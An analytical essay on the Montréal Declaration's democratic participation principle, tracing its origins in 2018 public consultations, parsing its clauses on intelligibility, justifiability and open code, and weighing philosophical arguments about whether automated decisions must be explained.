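# The Montréal Declaration's democratic participation principle and its demand for intelligible AI

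## Where did the Declaration's demand for intelligible AI come from?

Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018; "the Declaration") sets out ten ethical principles for people who develop, use or regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They cover well-being, autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, caution, responsibility and sustainable development. The fifth, the democratic participation principle, requires that AI systems be intelligible, that their decisions be justifiable, and that citizens be able to examine, debate and control the systems.

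The university launched the project on 3 November 2017, at the end of a two-day forum in Montréal that it had organised with the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's public research funds. It presented a short preliminary text that day. Over the following year, the project team consulted citizens, experts and interest groups on the text, a process it called co-construction, and then published the final version.

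The Declaration's credits list eighteen authors. Most worked at Université de Montréal, others at Université Laval, McGill University and the Université du Québec à Montréal, and one, the moral philosopher Peter Railton, at the University of Michigan. They include lawyers, public health researchers and computer scientists such as the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Four belong to Montréal's Centre de recherche en éthique: its director Christine Tappolet, the political philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the design professor Christophe Abrassart and the ethicist Martin Gibert. According to Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, Dilhac led the committee that developed the Declaration and Abrassart led the public deliberations. Another author, the Laval philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, has argued that institutions owe citizens explanations of automated decisions,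 but he was not one of the nine people who drafted the preliminary text.

### Why learned models are opaque

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions. The organisers' interim report of June 2018 compares the older kind of algorithm to a cooking recipe, because someone fixed the steps in advance and other people can read them (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018). If a benefits office rejects every application from a household above a certain income, for example, a rejected applicant can find the rule and dispute it.

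A learning algorithm, as the organisers describe it, produces its own model from data. Engineers supply many examples, such as past applications and their outcomes, and the program adjusts the model until its outputs fit them. In a neural network the model is a very large collection of numbers, each of which contributes a little to each output. No line of the code contains a rule about income, and an engineer may be able to inspect every number and still have no useful answer for the applicant. A company may also keep its code and data secret, even when the system is simple enough to follow. Publishing the code removes the secrecy but does much less to make the numbers understandable.

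### The text of November 2017

The preliminary version had seven values (well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility), with one sentence for each. The one on democracy was that AI development should promote informed participation in public life, cooperation and democratic debate, with no mention of intelligibility, explanation or access to code. It dealt with AI's effect on public life, whereas the final principle makes AI itself subject to public examination and control.

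The text on privacy came closest to demanding intelligibility. It said that people who use AI should have access to their personal data and to the kinds of information an algorithm uses, but not to how the algorithm uses that information. The sentence on knowledge was about critical thinking and protection against propaganda.

The text's silence on opaque systems is weak evidence that its nine drafters had not thought about them. The text was only seven sentences long, and the organisers explain that they deliberately kept it schematic and uncontroversial so that public deliberation could interpret and complete it.

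### The workshops of 2018

Between February and May 2018 the team ran about fifteen workshops with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Most were three-hour "citizen cafés" in public libraries. The team also held two full-day sessions, at the Société des arts technologiques in Montréal and the Musée de la civilisation in Québec City. Participants sat at 45 tables, each devoted to one of five sectors: health (12 tables), the smart city and connected objects (11), education (9), the courts and predictive policing (8) and work (5).

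Sessions opened with a talk on AI and its ethics, and participants received a booklet with the seven values, a glossary and examples of possible recommendations. Each table then read a story set in Quebec in 2025. In one, Sylvia has hacked her unfaithful partner's smart refrigerator and put him in hospital. An algorithm estimates an 80 percent chance that she will reoffend and recommends two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, but the judge prefers a new rehabilitation programme on which the algorithm has no data. In another, every job application passes through an AI that analyses a video of the candidate. Participants wrote down the ethical issues they saw, discussed them, and chose two or three as priorities. They then proposed measures for 2018–2020 and wrote the front page of an imaginary newspaper reporting on one of them.

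The June report sorts the priorities by value:

| Value in the 2017 text | Tables that made it a priority (of 45) |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | 29 |
| Autonomy | 26 |
| Privacy | 25 |
| Well-being | 23 |
| Knowledge | 21 |
| Justice | 21 |
| Democracy | 16 |

Democracy came last, chosen by 16 discussion tables. Seven of these were in the smart city sector, and only one of the 12 health tables and one of the nine education tables chose it. Participatory mechanisms, such as public consultations, were also proposed less often than other remedies. Only 13 tables suggested them, compared with 34 for legal measures and 29 for training.

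Democratic participation ended up with ten clauses, more than any other principle in the Declaration, which these figures would hardly predict if they were votes. They are not quite votes, since participants formulated the issues but the organisers classified them in their analysis. Forty-five tables with at most three priorities each could produce at most 135 entries, but the column adds up to 161, so some issues must count under several values unless some tables set more than three priorities. One table on self-driving cars, for example, had a single priority that stood for both well-being and autonomy. The organisers also describe only one value per sector in detail. Four of the eight justice tables made democracy a priority, but the report does not explain what they meant by it.

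A low score for democracy is compatible with a strong demand for intelligibility, because much of the discussion of opaque systems was classified under other headings. For the courts and policing, it appears under responsibility. Participants worried that nobody could answer for a decision if nobody could retrace what had gone into it. Seven of those eight tables proposed legal measures, and the organisers give most prominence to laws on transparency. The tables wanted access to the algorithms and intelligible explanations of them, and several wanted open code for any AI in the justice system.

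### A proposed principle of transparency

In June the organisers listed issues that might justify new principles. One heading, with a question mark, was "towards a principle of transparency". The idea was that people should be able to understand an algorithmic decision and act on it, which means being able to check which criteria counted. The most concrete version came from a table at the Mordecai-Richler library in Montréal, which discussed the recruitment story on 10 March. It asked for transparency about variables, data and parameters, and for explanations of decisions in natural language. The report attributes words to a table only when the group agreed on them, so the request was more than one person's remark, but it came from only one table.

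The organisers link explanation to finding discriminatory bias, deciding who is responsible for an error, and dealing with the sense of injustice that follows a refusal of a job, social assistance or insurance. They add that explanations have to be simple enough for everyone, and that citizens need some digital literacy to use them. They also suggest open-source development as a way to make explanations accessible. Access to the code is not enough, however, because, as noted above, a person with the full code of a learned model may still have no explanation.

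Participants twice objected that transparency could make systems easier to hack. But another participant worried about who would check the hidden workings of an AI that analyses things too complex for the human mind.

The organisers linked the proposed principle to knowledge, responsibility and justice, but not to democracy. The June report does, however, connect opacity with democracy in two places. Smart city participants thought that citizens needed some transparency about how companies develop connected objects to make informed collective decisions about them. A discussion table on work listed the obscuring of decision-making processes under democracy, and warned of a "black box society" in which talk of urgency displaces informed debate. The work table is the better documented of the two, and consisted of nearly ten researchers and other specialists, and one citizen who had already attended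 a library session.

### From transparency to democratic participation

The summary of the full report, Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *Rapport de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable* (2018), repeats the June paragraph almost word for word but renames the "principle of transparency" a "principle of explicability or justifiability". The heading now refers to issues that led to new principles, rather than issues that could lead to them.

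The heading is not literally true of explicability, which did not become a principle of the Declaration, unlike the summary's other candidates (diversity, equity, caution and environmental sustainability). Its content went into the fifth principle, whose opening statement includes justifiability alongside intelligibility and accessibility, and which has a clause about reasons in language that affected people can understand. The worry about hacking also has a counterpart, an exception to open code for public algorithms that would be dangerous if misused. Solidarity became a principle without having been a candidate, so the workshop findings were evidently not simply copied into the final text.

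In the full report, the team says it got from the preliminary version to the final one through reflection that relied on the results of the consultation. It wanted to cover priority issues, balance the values against each other and keep the whole coherent. The team remarks that there is no algorithm for this task and calls the process deliberation. This is a reasonable description of how committees write principles, but it doesn't specifically explain why explanation was moved from the borders of knowledge, responsibility and justice into democracy.

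A drafter may have moved the demand for intelligibility into the democratic participation principle because the final version has no separate principle of knowledge, one of the three places where the demand originally appeared, and because a public that cannot understand a system is badly placed to control it. This explanation is conjecture. The move may instead have come from the consultation in autumn 2018, which turned to democracy itself. However, the plan announced in June for that theme dealt with fake news, chatbots and the political use of personal data, which are rather different problems from an unexplained refusal of a benefit.

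### Who spoke, and who wrote

The organisers wanted groups that were diverse in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin, and argued that this improves the quality of deliberation. They achieved near parity between men and women, but report that a large majority of participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34. They also report that recruitment through university faculties and research centres reached many people who develop or use AI, while the libraries' local efforts did most to bring in the general public. Their demographic charts cover fewer than half of the 500 participants.

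One small episode suggests that it mattered who took part in the consultations. On 25 April 2018, two philosophy students ran a café at the Maison d'Haïti in Montréal with secondary-school students and retired people from the neighbourhood. They discussed a smart refrigerator, as other groups had. This group talked about cooking as a human relationship and about the "touch of love" in it, which had not come up in the other types of consultation. Different participants might also have put more or less emphasis on explanations.

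The organisers' influence is harder to measure. They wrote the stories, supplied the vocabulary of values and gave the opening talks. Ethicists also had to point out arguments they considered mistaken or biased. None of this is improper, and people new to AI need some such preparation to discuss it. But it means the requests were not simply opinions that participants already held. One written submission, by Ariane Quintal, Matthew Sample and Eric Racine, warned that the Declaration could drift into technocracy and fail to be really democratic.

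The authors also did not need the workshops to learn about opacity, and could plausibly have written clauses on intelligibility without consulting anyone. All nine drafters of the 2017 text are among the final text's eighteen authors. During 2018 the team was in contact with the Royal Society and with European expert groups on AI, and through these contacts it noticed that ethical guidelines were converging. The Toronto Declaration's *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, a human rights text from the same year, states that machine learning systems "can be opaque and include unexplainable processes".

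The university describes the public's role more strongly in one document than in another. According to the abstract of the full report, which the repository titles in English *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*, co-construction "led to" the Declaration. The credits in Université de Montréal's *The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* attribute the writing to a scientific team that "draws on a citizen consultation process", and this weaker wording fits the evidence better. Requests for explanation certainly came before the new clauses, and the team states that it relied on the consultation as a whole. The match between the Mordecai-Richler table's request and the clause on understandable reasons makes some influence likely. But neither the June findings nor the team's account of the redrafting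 connects a particular request to a particular clause, so they do not establish that citizens caused the change. Dated drafts could show whether they did, as could minutes of the meetings where the authors rewrote the sentence on democracy.

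## What does the democratic participation principle require?

The fifth principle consists of a general statement and ten clauses. The statement says that AI systems must be intelligible, justifiable and accessible, and that people must be able to subject them to democratic scrutiny, debate and control. The words "must be able to" come from the French version, *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018). The English version from Université de Montréal has "must be subjected", which would require a debate about every AI system, however minor. The French makes better sense, since most of the clauses give people the means to check a system rather than requiring anyone to check it. The Declaration has no rule on which language prevails, and the two versions differ in several other places.

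### Intelligible systems and justifiable decisions

The glossary defines two of the three criteria. An AI system is intelligible if someone with the right expertise can understand the mathematical model and processes behind it. A decision is justified if non-trivial reasons motivate it and someone can communicate them in natural language. Intelligibility therefore applies to a whole system, while justifiability applies to a single decision. Under clause 5.2, the audience for the justification is the people who use the system or live with the consequences. The glossary does not define accessibility, although the clauses on open code and open research partly indicate what it means.

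A system can be intelligible without its decisions being justifiable, and vice versa. An engineer may understand every step of a scoring formula whose pass mark was picked at random, but there is no non-trivial reason for refusing a person who falls just below that mark. Conversely, a doctor may have good medical reasons for following a recommendation although nobody can follow the model's calculations. This probably does not satisfy the glossary, which asks for the reasons that motivated the system's decision, not reasons someone else could give. "Motivate" is an awkward word here. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable (2023), a summary of the project's online questionnaire, includes a respondent's warning against assuming "any internal motive or intent" in an algorithm. The reasons that motivated a decision probably have to be understood as the factors that affected the output, because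 otherwise no AI decision could be justifiable.

The reasons also need only be non-trivial; they don't have to be good. If a lender's model gives lower scores to everyone from a poor district, the lender can state that reason in one sentence, and it is not trivial. The decision is therefore justifiable in the glossary's sense, even though it may well breach clause 6.1, on discrimination. A justification can give people grounds to complain about an outcome as well as a reason to accept it.

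Clause 5.1 requires intelligibility only to a system's creators (*concepteurs*, or designers, in French), and only where the system makes decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. It does not require the public, or the hospital or ministry that buys the system, to understand it. In *Les chantiers prioritaires et leurs recommandations pour le développement responsable de l'IA*, the part of the project's report on priority areas, Voarino, Gagné and colleagues (2018) explain that such a duty stops a company from protecting itself by declaring that nobody understands the details of its algorithm and that it could neither foresee nor prevent a bad result. They concede that even specialists find these algorithms hard to understand, but warn in a footnote against exaggerating the difficulty for designers. Clause 5.1 has no exception for accurate systems that nobody understands,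 so on a literal reading it excludes them from such decisions.

### What users and affected people are owed

Under clause 5.2, the same kinds of decisions should always be justifiable in language that users and affected people understand. The users include professionals. The full report (Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable, 2018) calls for training that enables everyone who works with AI decision aids to justify their decisions, citing the democratic participation principle as the source of this demand. A caseworker therefore needs an explanation of the model's output that she can pass on to the affected person. That person can use it to contest the decision, and perhaps to check whether the data and parameters were relevant.

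Article 5.2 requires a decision to be justifiable, but does not expressly require an organisation to send anyone its reasons. Voarino and colleagues go further, writing that designers must be able to state an algorithm's parameters and aims in ordinary language and must actually do so. They call a system that gives people no such information a "silent box", as opposed to a black box, whose code the company keeps secret. However, they are writing about explanations for educated non-specialists, while 5.2 requires language that the affected people themselves understand. This is a higher standard where those people read poorly or speak another language.

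People can hardly ask for a justification if they do not know an AI system was involved. Under clause 5.8, anyone who uses a service should know if an AI system made a decision that concerns or affects them. This is narrower than clause 5.2 because it does not cover people who are affected by a decision but are not using a service, such as someone whom police software flags as a risk.

Under clause 5.9, chatbot users should easily be able to tell whether they are talking to a machine or a person. The French version uses the firmer *doit pouvoir* ("must be able to"). Most respondents to the online questionnaire found it unacceptable for a chatbot to give medical or legal advice without telling users that it is a chatbot. One disagreed, arguing that airline passengers do not ask whether the pilot or the autopilot is flying. But passengers don't have to decide how much to trust advice from the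 autopilot. Another respondent pointed out that people may treat advice differently once they know its source.

### Code, errors and checks

Clause 5.3 gives the relevant public authorities and stakeholders access to the code of all algorithms, public or private, for verification and control. A company may keep its code from the public but not from a regulator. Voarino and colleagues accept commercial secrecy within this limit, and argue that public authorities have a duty to investigate when discrimination violates fundamental rights. The Declaration does not define "stakeholders", so the term might include a patients' association or a competitor, a difference that would matter greatly to a company with trade secrets.

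Clause 5.5 requires public authorities to give everyone access to the code of the decision-making algorithms they use, unless an algorithm presents a high risk of serious danger if misused. This includes software that an authority has bought, even if the vendor considers the code a trade secret. The risk that applicants would word their forms to suit an agency's model hardly amounts to serious danger, so it wouldn't justify withholding the code.

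Both clauses are about code, which reveals little about a learned model. The glossary distinguishes an algorithm, a series of operations, from the model that a system builds from data during training. An agency could comply with the letter of 5.5 by publishing its training program and withholding the numbers it learned. Such a narrow reading of 5.3 is implausible given its stated purpose, because inspectors cannot verify a decision without those numbers. Neither clause mentions training data, although Voarino and colleagues attribute much algorithmic discrimination to it. There is a good reason not to publish that data to everyone, since it may consist of people's personal records, and clause 3.5 requires confidentiality.

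Clause 5.7 requires that "we" can verify at all times that AI systems do what their makers programmed them for and what people use them for. These can differ, as when a model built to flag files for a second look does this well but is a poor basis for refusing anyone. The clause does not identify "we", but the project's recommendations assign verification to public and accrediting bodies. These bodies would audit algorithms with a high social risk before release and during operation, certify all systems in public organisations, and list certified systems in an online library. Auditors can test a system's results even if its designers cannot explain them, so 5.7 offers some protection where 5.1 fails.

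Clause 5.4 requires that any error, unexpected or undesirable effect, security breach or data leak be reported, once discovered, to the authorities, the stakeholders and the people affected. It sets no minimum level of seriousness and does not specify who must report.

Under clause 5.10, AI research should remain open and accessible to all. Respondents to the online questionnaire clearly agreed, and one also wanted results in plain language. The clause does not specify whether "accessible" means free to read or possible to understand.

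### Deliberation about public systems

Under clause 5.6, citizens should have the opportunity and skills to deliberate on the social parameters, objectives and limits of use of public AI systems that have a significant impact on their lives. The Declaration does not define "social parameters", but an example that Voarino and colleagues take from Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* illustrates the idea. A recruitment model at Xerox gave low marks to candidates who lived far from work, many of them in poor areas. Xerox changed the model, accepting a small loss of efficiency for the sake of fairness. The weight given to distance is plausibly a social parameter, since setting it means choosing between efficiency and fairness. Xerox made that choice alone, as 5.6 would have allowed a private company to do.

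The word "skills" implies that somebody has to teach them, which the full report treats as a matter of digital literacy. The report also calls for citizens to take part from the design stage. Voarino and colleagues even imagine "citizen coding" of the social parameters at a later stage, done by many deliberating groups who would need only general digital literacy. Clause 5.6 gives citizens a chance to deliberate but no vote or veto, so it falls short of the "control" in the general statement.

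### An invented example: a refused benefit

Suppose a public agency uses a model to decide who receives a benefit. Every applicant starts with a score of 0.70, the model adds or subtracts points for particular facts, and the agency pays applicants who reach 0.60. One applicant loses 0.12 for a gap in her declared income and 0.09 for short residence, and gains 0.03 for dependants:

0.70 − 0.12 − 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.52

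The model refuses her. If she corrects the income record, the first deduction disappears and her score rises to 0.64, which is enough. Real learned models are rarely this simple, but the example shows what the clauses provide:

| Audience | Clause | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| The model's creators | 5.1 | An understanding of the whole formula and of how training set its numbers |
| The applicant | 5.8, 5.2 | Notice that a model decided, and the main factors in plain words: the income gap and short residence |
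| The caseworker | 5.2 | An account that she can understand and pass on to the applicant |
| Competent authorities and stakeholders | 5.3, 5.4 | The code, and a report if, say, faulty software had deleted part of the income record |
| Everyone | 5.5 | The code of the decision algorithm |
| Citizens | 5.6 | A chance to debate whether residence should count, what the model is for and when the agency may use it |

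Clause 5.9 would apply only if the applicant dealt with a chatbot. Clause 5.7 also requires that someone be able to check that the model does its job, for example by testing whether it rejects eligible applicants.

The list of factors helps the applicant by identifying a record she can correct. But her short residence was just as decisive as the income gap, because without the deduction for residence she would have scored 0.61 and received the benefit despite the gap. She can do nothing about her short residence except wait. The list includes the size of the deduction but no reason for counting residence at all.

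Here the list meets only the first half of clause 5.2's definition of justification. It makes the most important factors and parameters transparent, but a justification should also take the same form as the one we would demand of a human who made the same kind of decision. If an official told the applicant only that she had lost 0.09 for residence, we would expect the official to also cite a rule that makes residence relevant and show that it applies to her. The opposite failure is also possible. An official who dislikes an applicant may refuse her and then cite a good rule, giving a justification that has the right form but conceals the factor that shaped the decision.

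The French text does not contain the word "form", so it gives little support to reconciling the two halves by reading that word narrowly, as plain words about an individual case. It requires a justification similar (*semblable*) to those we would demand of a human being, and it uses "must" where the English uses "should". Together with the glossary's requirement of non-trivial reasons, this wording supports the stricter reading, on which the applicant should receive both the factors that moved her score and the rule that makes them relevant. One respondent to the online questionnaire thought we should not be more demanding of AI than of humans. Clause 5.2 takes human justification as its model, but the disclosure of parameters goes beyond what most officials could tell us about their own judgement.

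Even the rule does not establish whether residence should count. We do not normally expect a caseworker to defend the policy behind the rules, and 5.2 does not require a model to do so. That question belongs in the deliberation described in 5.6, where citizens can discuss the policy before the agency applies it to anyone.

### Limits from the other principles

The Declaration's introduction makes clear that these clauses are not absolute, even though many use words such as "must" and "always". The ten principles have no hierarchy, and circumstances may give one more weight than another. Readers must interpret them coherently, and as a general rule the scope of one principle limits the scope of another. These rules call for a compromise where two principles overlap, but they don't specify which should give way.

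Clauses 5.5 and 8.2 overlap on open code. Clause 8.2 calls it prudent to restrict public access to an algorithm whose misuse would endanger public health or safety. The clauses conflict little over public decision algorithms, because 5.5 already contains an exception and the French versions of both clauses use the same test, a serious danger with a high probability. Under the English 8.2, the misuse itself must be probable. An algorithm that would be very dangerous if misused, but that few people are likely to misuse, is therefore a case for restriction under the French 8.2 but not the English.

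Inspection by authorities under 5.3 is also compatible with 8.2, which restricts only open access and public dissemination, although sharing with a very wide circle of stakeholders would come close to public dissemination. Open research is harder to reconcile with caution, because 5.10 makes no exception for dangerous research, while 8.1 calls for mechanisms to limit harmful uses of AI research. The wording slightly favours caution, since research "should" remain open whereas the mechanisms are "necessary".

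Clause 9.2 reserves the final decision for a human being in the same areas that 5.1 and 5.2 cover, which are life, quality of life and reputation. The English version says that the human "must" decide, but only where time and circumstance permit, while the French says "should" and has no such condition. Université de Montréal keeps the English wording on its website, so the mismatch remains. If organisations followed 9.2, AI systems would rarely make the decisions that 5.1, 5.2 and 5.8 are about. These clauses keep their purpose only if a decision "made by" an AI system includes one that a human makes on its recommendation. Voarino and colleagues support this reading, as they want justifications for decisions that AI systems make or strongly influence.

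In the benefit example, a caseworker would then confirm or overturn the model's refusal. If she confirms it on the model's grounds, the factors behind the score largely explain her decision. If she relies on something else, such as a letter from an employer, those factors explain only the recommendation, and she must give the applicant her own reasons. Clause 9.2 also requires her decision to be free and informed, which it can hardly be if she does not understand why the model recommended a refusal, so to that extent 5.2 supports 9.2.

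Clause 9.5 is harder to reconcile with the fifth principle. Under this clause, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used a reliable system if it causes harm in its intended use. The glossary defines reliability as a probability of success between 51 and 100 percent, so a benefit model that got four decisions in ten wrong could count as reliable. Voarino and colleagues reject such a low standard when they discuss COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. They argue that being better than chance overall does not make its use legitimate if it sacrifices the fundamental interests of too many people. The rule of coherent interpretation allows a narrower reading of 9.5, on which an agency can still be blamed if it ignored errors it had to report under 5.4 or used a model whose refusals it could not justify.

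## Does democracy require that automated decisions be explained?

The Declaration lists what people should be able to learn about an automated decision, but its clauses do not explain why a democracy must give them this information. One argument that it must starts from public reason, an idea associated with the American philosopher John Rawls. Citizens of a free society reasonably disagree about religion and morality, yet the same laws bind all of them. A government that can defend a law only by appealing to beliefs some citizens reasonably reject subjects those citizens to the will of the others. Public reason therefore requires people in power to justify what they do on grounds everyone can share, such as equal basic liberty, equality of opportunity or widely accepted science.

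The organisers of the Declaration's consultations took a similar view of their own task, writing in their June 2018 report that public ethics requires arguments people can accept in a pluralist society. But this is a standard for debating ethics, and applying it to a computer's refusal of a loan requires a further argument.

### From laws to algorithms

Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, defines an organisation as accountable to someone if it must justify its conduct to that person and may face a sanction if she finds the justification inadequate. Suppose a bank's scoring system refuses a customer a loan and she asks why. The bank describes the system and defends its use, perhaps by citing the past success of its machine learning methods, but she doubts that such methods are sound at all. If the bank's standards settle the dispute, accountability becomes a formality,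 but if hers do, one customer with unusual views can veto even an accurate and fair system. Binns argues that the bank must therefore defend the system by standards of evidence and fairness that all reasonable people could accept.

These standards constrain both the organisations that make decisions and the people who object to them. An insurer may find that women drive more responsibly on average, but people can reasonably dispute whether this correlation alone justifies treating individual drivers differently. A tenant whom landlords used to favour because of his religion has no valid complaint if a rental agency removes that bias from its data, because his religion is not a reason that everyone should accept for giving him a flat.

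Binns leaves the exact content of the shared standards to reflection among equal citizens. He notes that philosophers have mainly applied public reason to coercion by the state, although some extend it to private organisations or to decision-making power in general. The argument is therefore stronger for a benefits agency than for a bank. Clause 5.2 of the Declaration requires justifiable decisions from both, so using the argument to support the clause requires the broader view of public reason.

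Binns thinks public reason does not automatically rule out opaque models. If a bank can say only that a neural network produced the refusal, we may decide that its justification fails by default. In other cases, a system's goal matters more than its workings. Someone assessing a search engine may care more about whether it favours popular or novel pages than about how it ranks them. This point is little help to the refused benefit applicant in the earlier example, who already knows what the model is for and wants to know why it turned her down.

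### Maclure's case for a legal duty

Jocelyn Maclure, one of the Declaration's authors, went further and proposed a duty in law. He chaired the Quebec government's advisory commission on ethics in science and technology from 2017 to 2024, according to the Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences' *Jocelyn Maclure*. He moved to McGill in 2021, the year in which he published "AI, Explainability and Public Reason", as McGill University's *Jocelyn Maclure* records. His argument runs roughly as follows:

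1. Organisations whose decisions affect people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities owe those people reasons that are publicly available and compatible with a political conception of justice.
2. People can examine and contest these reasons only if the organisation can state them.
3. An organisation that automates a decision remains responsible for it, and so still owes the reasons.
4. Learned models are often opaque, and nobody can simply translate their code into a justification in ordinary language.
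5. The law should therefore oblige organisations that automate such decisions to demonstrate that they can explain and justify them.

Under Maclure's duty, an agency would have to show that it could explain any refusal, but would not necessarily have to send every applicant an explanation. Clause 5.2 is similar in this respect. Clause 5.1 differs from Maclure's account by placing its duty on a system's creators rather than on the organisation that chooses to automate. The resemblance to 5.2 does not show that his theory shaped the clause, because the Declaration came out three years before his article and had seventeen other authors.

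### Are human decisions any more transparent?

A popular objection is that human minds are opaque too. A caseworker cannot report what happened in her brain when she refused an application, and the reasons she gives may be a simplified story she constructed afterwards. We usually accept such reasons from people, so it seems unfair to demand more from machines. *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* describes a legal version, the "universal inscrutability argument", which holds that brains are as inaccessible as AI black boxes, so automated legal decisions should face only the duties of explanation that the law already imposes.

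This objection is good against anyone who demands a complete causal account of each output, but weaker against Maclure, who wants reasons that people can assess. He replies that it compares one isolated brain with one isolated network, although people in public institutions don't reason alone. A judge hears opposing arguments and writes a judgment, which an appeal court can overturn. A caseworker applies published rules, and her manager or a tribunal can reopen the file. These procedures expose bad reasons even if nobody can look inside the judge's or caseworker's head.

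A tribunal can review a refusal whether it came from a person or a model. If institutions can hold people to account even though their reasoning is opaque, perhaps they can do the same for decisions made by opaque software. Maclure partly agrees. He argues that interpretable algorithms are only one possible answer, and that social and institutional answers are in many cases more trustworthy than technical ones. For instance, a benefits agency could have a caseworker decide a disputed application afresh. She would give reasons under the agency's rules, and the applicant could appeal against them. A program that generates an explanation of the model's output may describe the model wrongly, and the applicant cannot cross-examine it. The caseworker's review is better only if she has the time and authority to disagree with the model.

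In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters describes another difference between people and machines. People who give reasons for a decision often go on to adjust their thinking and conduct to fit those reasons. A caseworker who says she refused an application because of a missing tax return has given her colleagues a standard to hold her to, and she will probably feel some pressure to treat the next such application the same way. AI explanation systems have no such tendency. A program may list the missing return as the main factor in one decision without making the model any more likely to treat it that way in the next. People who are used to human explanations may wrongly expect the program's explanation to have this effect.

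Peters describes a tendency, and people sometimes act against the reasons they give. An organisation can also commit itself to a rule and test its model against that rule. The commitment still comes from the organisation, and Maclure places the duty there.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2023) answers the objection differently. Even if a human decision-maker gives no reasons, we can often find an explanation in the social norms and habits around her. We know much less about what drives a learned model. This suggests that human decisions are easier to understand. It doesn't support the Rawlsian view that the decision-maker must supply the reasons, since it may be enough that someone can find them.

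### Is it enough to justify the system?

In a 2023 article on medical AI, Da Silva uses Maclure's emphasis on institutions to argue against him. If public reason requires us to know how an AI system reaches its outputs, it holds software to a stricter standard than drugs, since doctors have long prescribed lithium and paracetamol without fully understanding how they work. If public reason requires only good reasons for permitting the system, regulators can give those reasons without explaining individual outputs.

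Health care already has many procedures for producing such reasons. In Canada, a new tool may have to pass ethics review, clinical trials, and a federal review of its safety and efficacy before a province decides whether to pay for it. Doctors must also follow professional guidelines and obtain informed consent. Da Silva thinks doctors should tell patients when a tool is opaque, just as they should tell them when a new drug is poorly understood, but that patients can make an informed choice without knowing how the tool works. He defends at least the lower-risk tools on this basis, and wants stronger regulators rather than a ban on unexplainable AI.

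Da Silva gives the example of a hypothetical tool that performs very well on diverse populations and new data, and leads to better health outcomes than the average practitioner did before. An analysis of its outputs then suggests that it relies on bizarre factors. Da Silva would investigate further but keep the tool on the market. This seems right, since withdrawing a tool that works, merely because we do not yet understand it, would harm patients.

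Maclure could answer that a diagnosis differs from a refusal of benefits. A biopsy can show whether a tool was right about a tumour, but a refusal applies a rule to a person, and often no later event reveals a mistake. Suppose a regulator approves a benefits model because it is right 97 percent of the time. If an agency uses the model on 100,000 applicants, about 3,000 of the decisions will be wrong, and an applicant who is refused cannot tell from the approval whether hers is one of them. She needs to know what counted against her to decide whether an appeal is worthwhile.

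Da Silva can partly answer this, because he also discusses the rationing of medical care and accepts that people need opportunities to have those decisions reviewed. A tribunal could examine the applicant's file without knowing anything about the model, and give her its own reasons. Maclure could welcome this as an institutional remedy, but they would still disagree about the first letter she receives. If it tells her only that she was refused on the basis of a well-tested model's output and may appeal, she will have little idea what to argue. Maclure has the better case on decisions of this kind, but Da Silva is more persuasive on diagnostic tools that doctors can check against later evidence.

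*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews 34 publications from the wider medical debate on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and finds no consensus and no trend over time.

### Justification without explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions have a right to a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In one of their examples, John gives blood because the transfusion service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

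Explanation software is meant to identify something like the reason that actually led to an output. According to Babic and colleagues, it usually fails because it builds a simpler model after the fact and reports what would have mattered in that model. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends treating the results of such tools as causal explanations at most. A list of factors also does not show whether they were good reasons for the decision. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, which would make patients trust it less once they understood it.

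The paper's main example is Tom, who is low in a queue for a kidney and asks why. An adequate answer would compare his medical need, the likely success of a transplant and how long he might live with it with those of the other patients. It might also have to show that his race played no part. In an extreme version, the algorithm ranks 50 older White patients in poor health ahead of 50 young Black patients in good health, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Even a perfect account of the algorithm's calculations would not make this ranking fair. The paper questions whether software should write the justification, since that requires choosing between moral principles. It suggests that a justification is most clearly owed in sensitive decisions about scarce resources, and that in less serious cases people might have to apply for one.

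A Canadian forerunner of this idea is Gillian Hadfield's *Explanation and justification*, a 2022 piece for the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Hadfield called for "justifiable AI", whose decisions people can defend under the rules and norms of their society.

The Declaration requires both intelligible systems and justifiable decisions. Babic and colleagues would keep justifiability but drop intelligibility wherever a simple model is inadequate. Their standard of justifiability also differs from that in the Declaration's glossary, which requires the reasons that motivated a decision. They require good reasons, whether or not these motivated it. An agency could therefore meet their standard by citing a sound rule on income when the model had based its decision on the applicant's postcode.

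Babic and colleagues defend this with an analogy to appeal courts, which assess the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without speculating about her psychology. But the trial judge wrote that opinion herself after considering the case, while a model's justification comes from someone else. They concede in a footnote that a bribe would matter on appeal, so the true cause of a decision is sometimes relevant. Racial bias is surely another case. They would look for it in the distribution of outcomes. That is a sensible way to find a pattern, but it may not settle whether bias affected Tom.

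An agency could avoid the problem by applying the good reasons directly to each person, but then it might not need the model. Babic and colleagues reply that we may know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much weight each deserves. A law school might agree to consider only college grades and an admission test, then use machine learning to find the combination that best identifies talented students. Such a model would be fairly easy to justify, but partly because it is simple enough for people to understand. It is harder to justify models with thousands of inputs, where nobody has agreed in advance which considerations are acceptable.

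### Explaining the final decision

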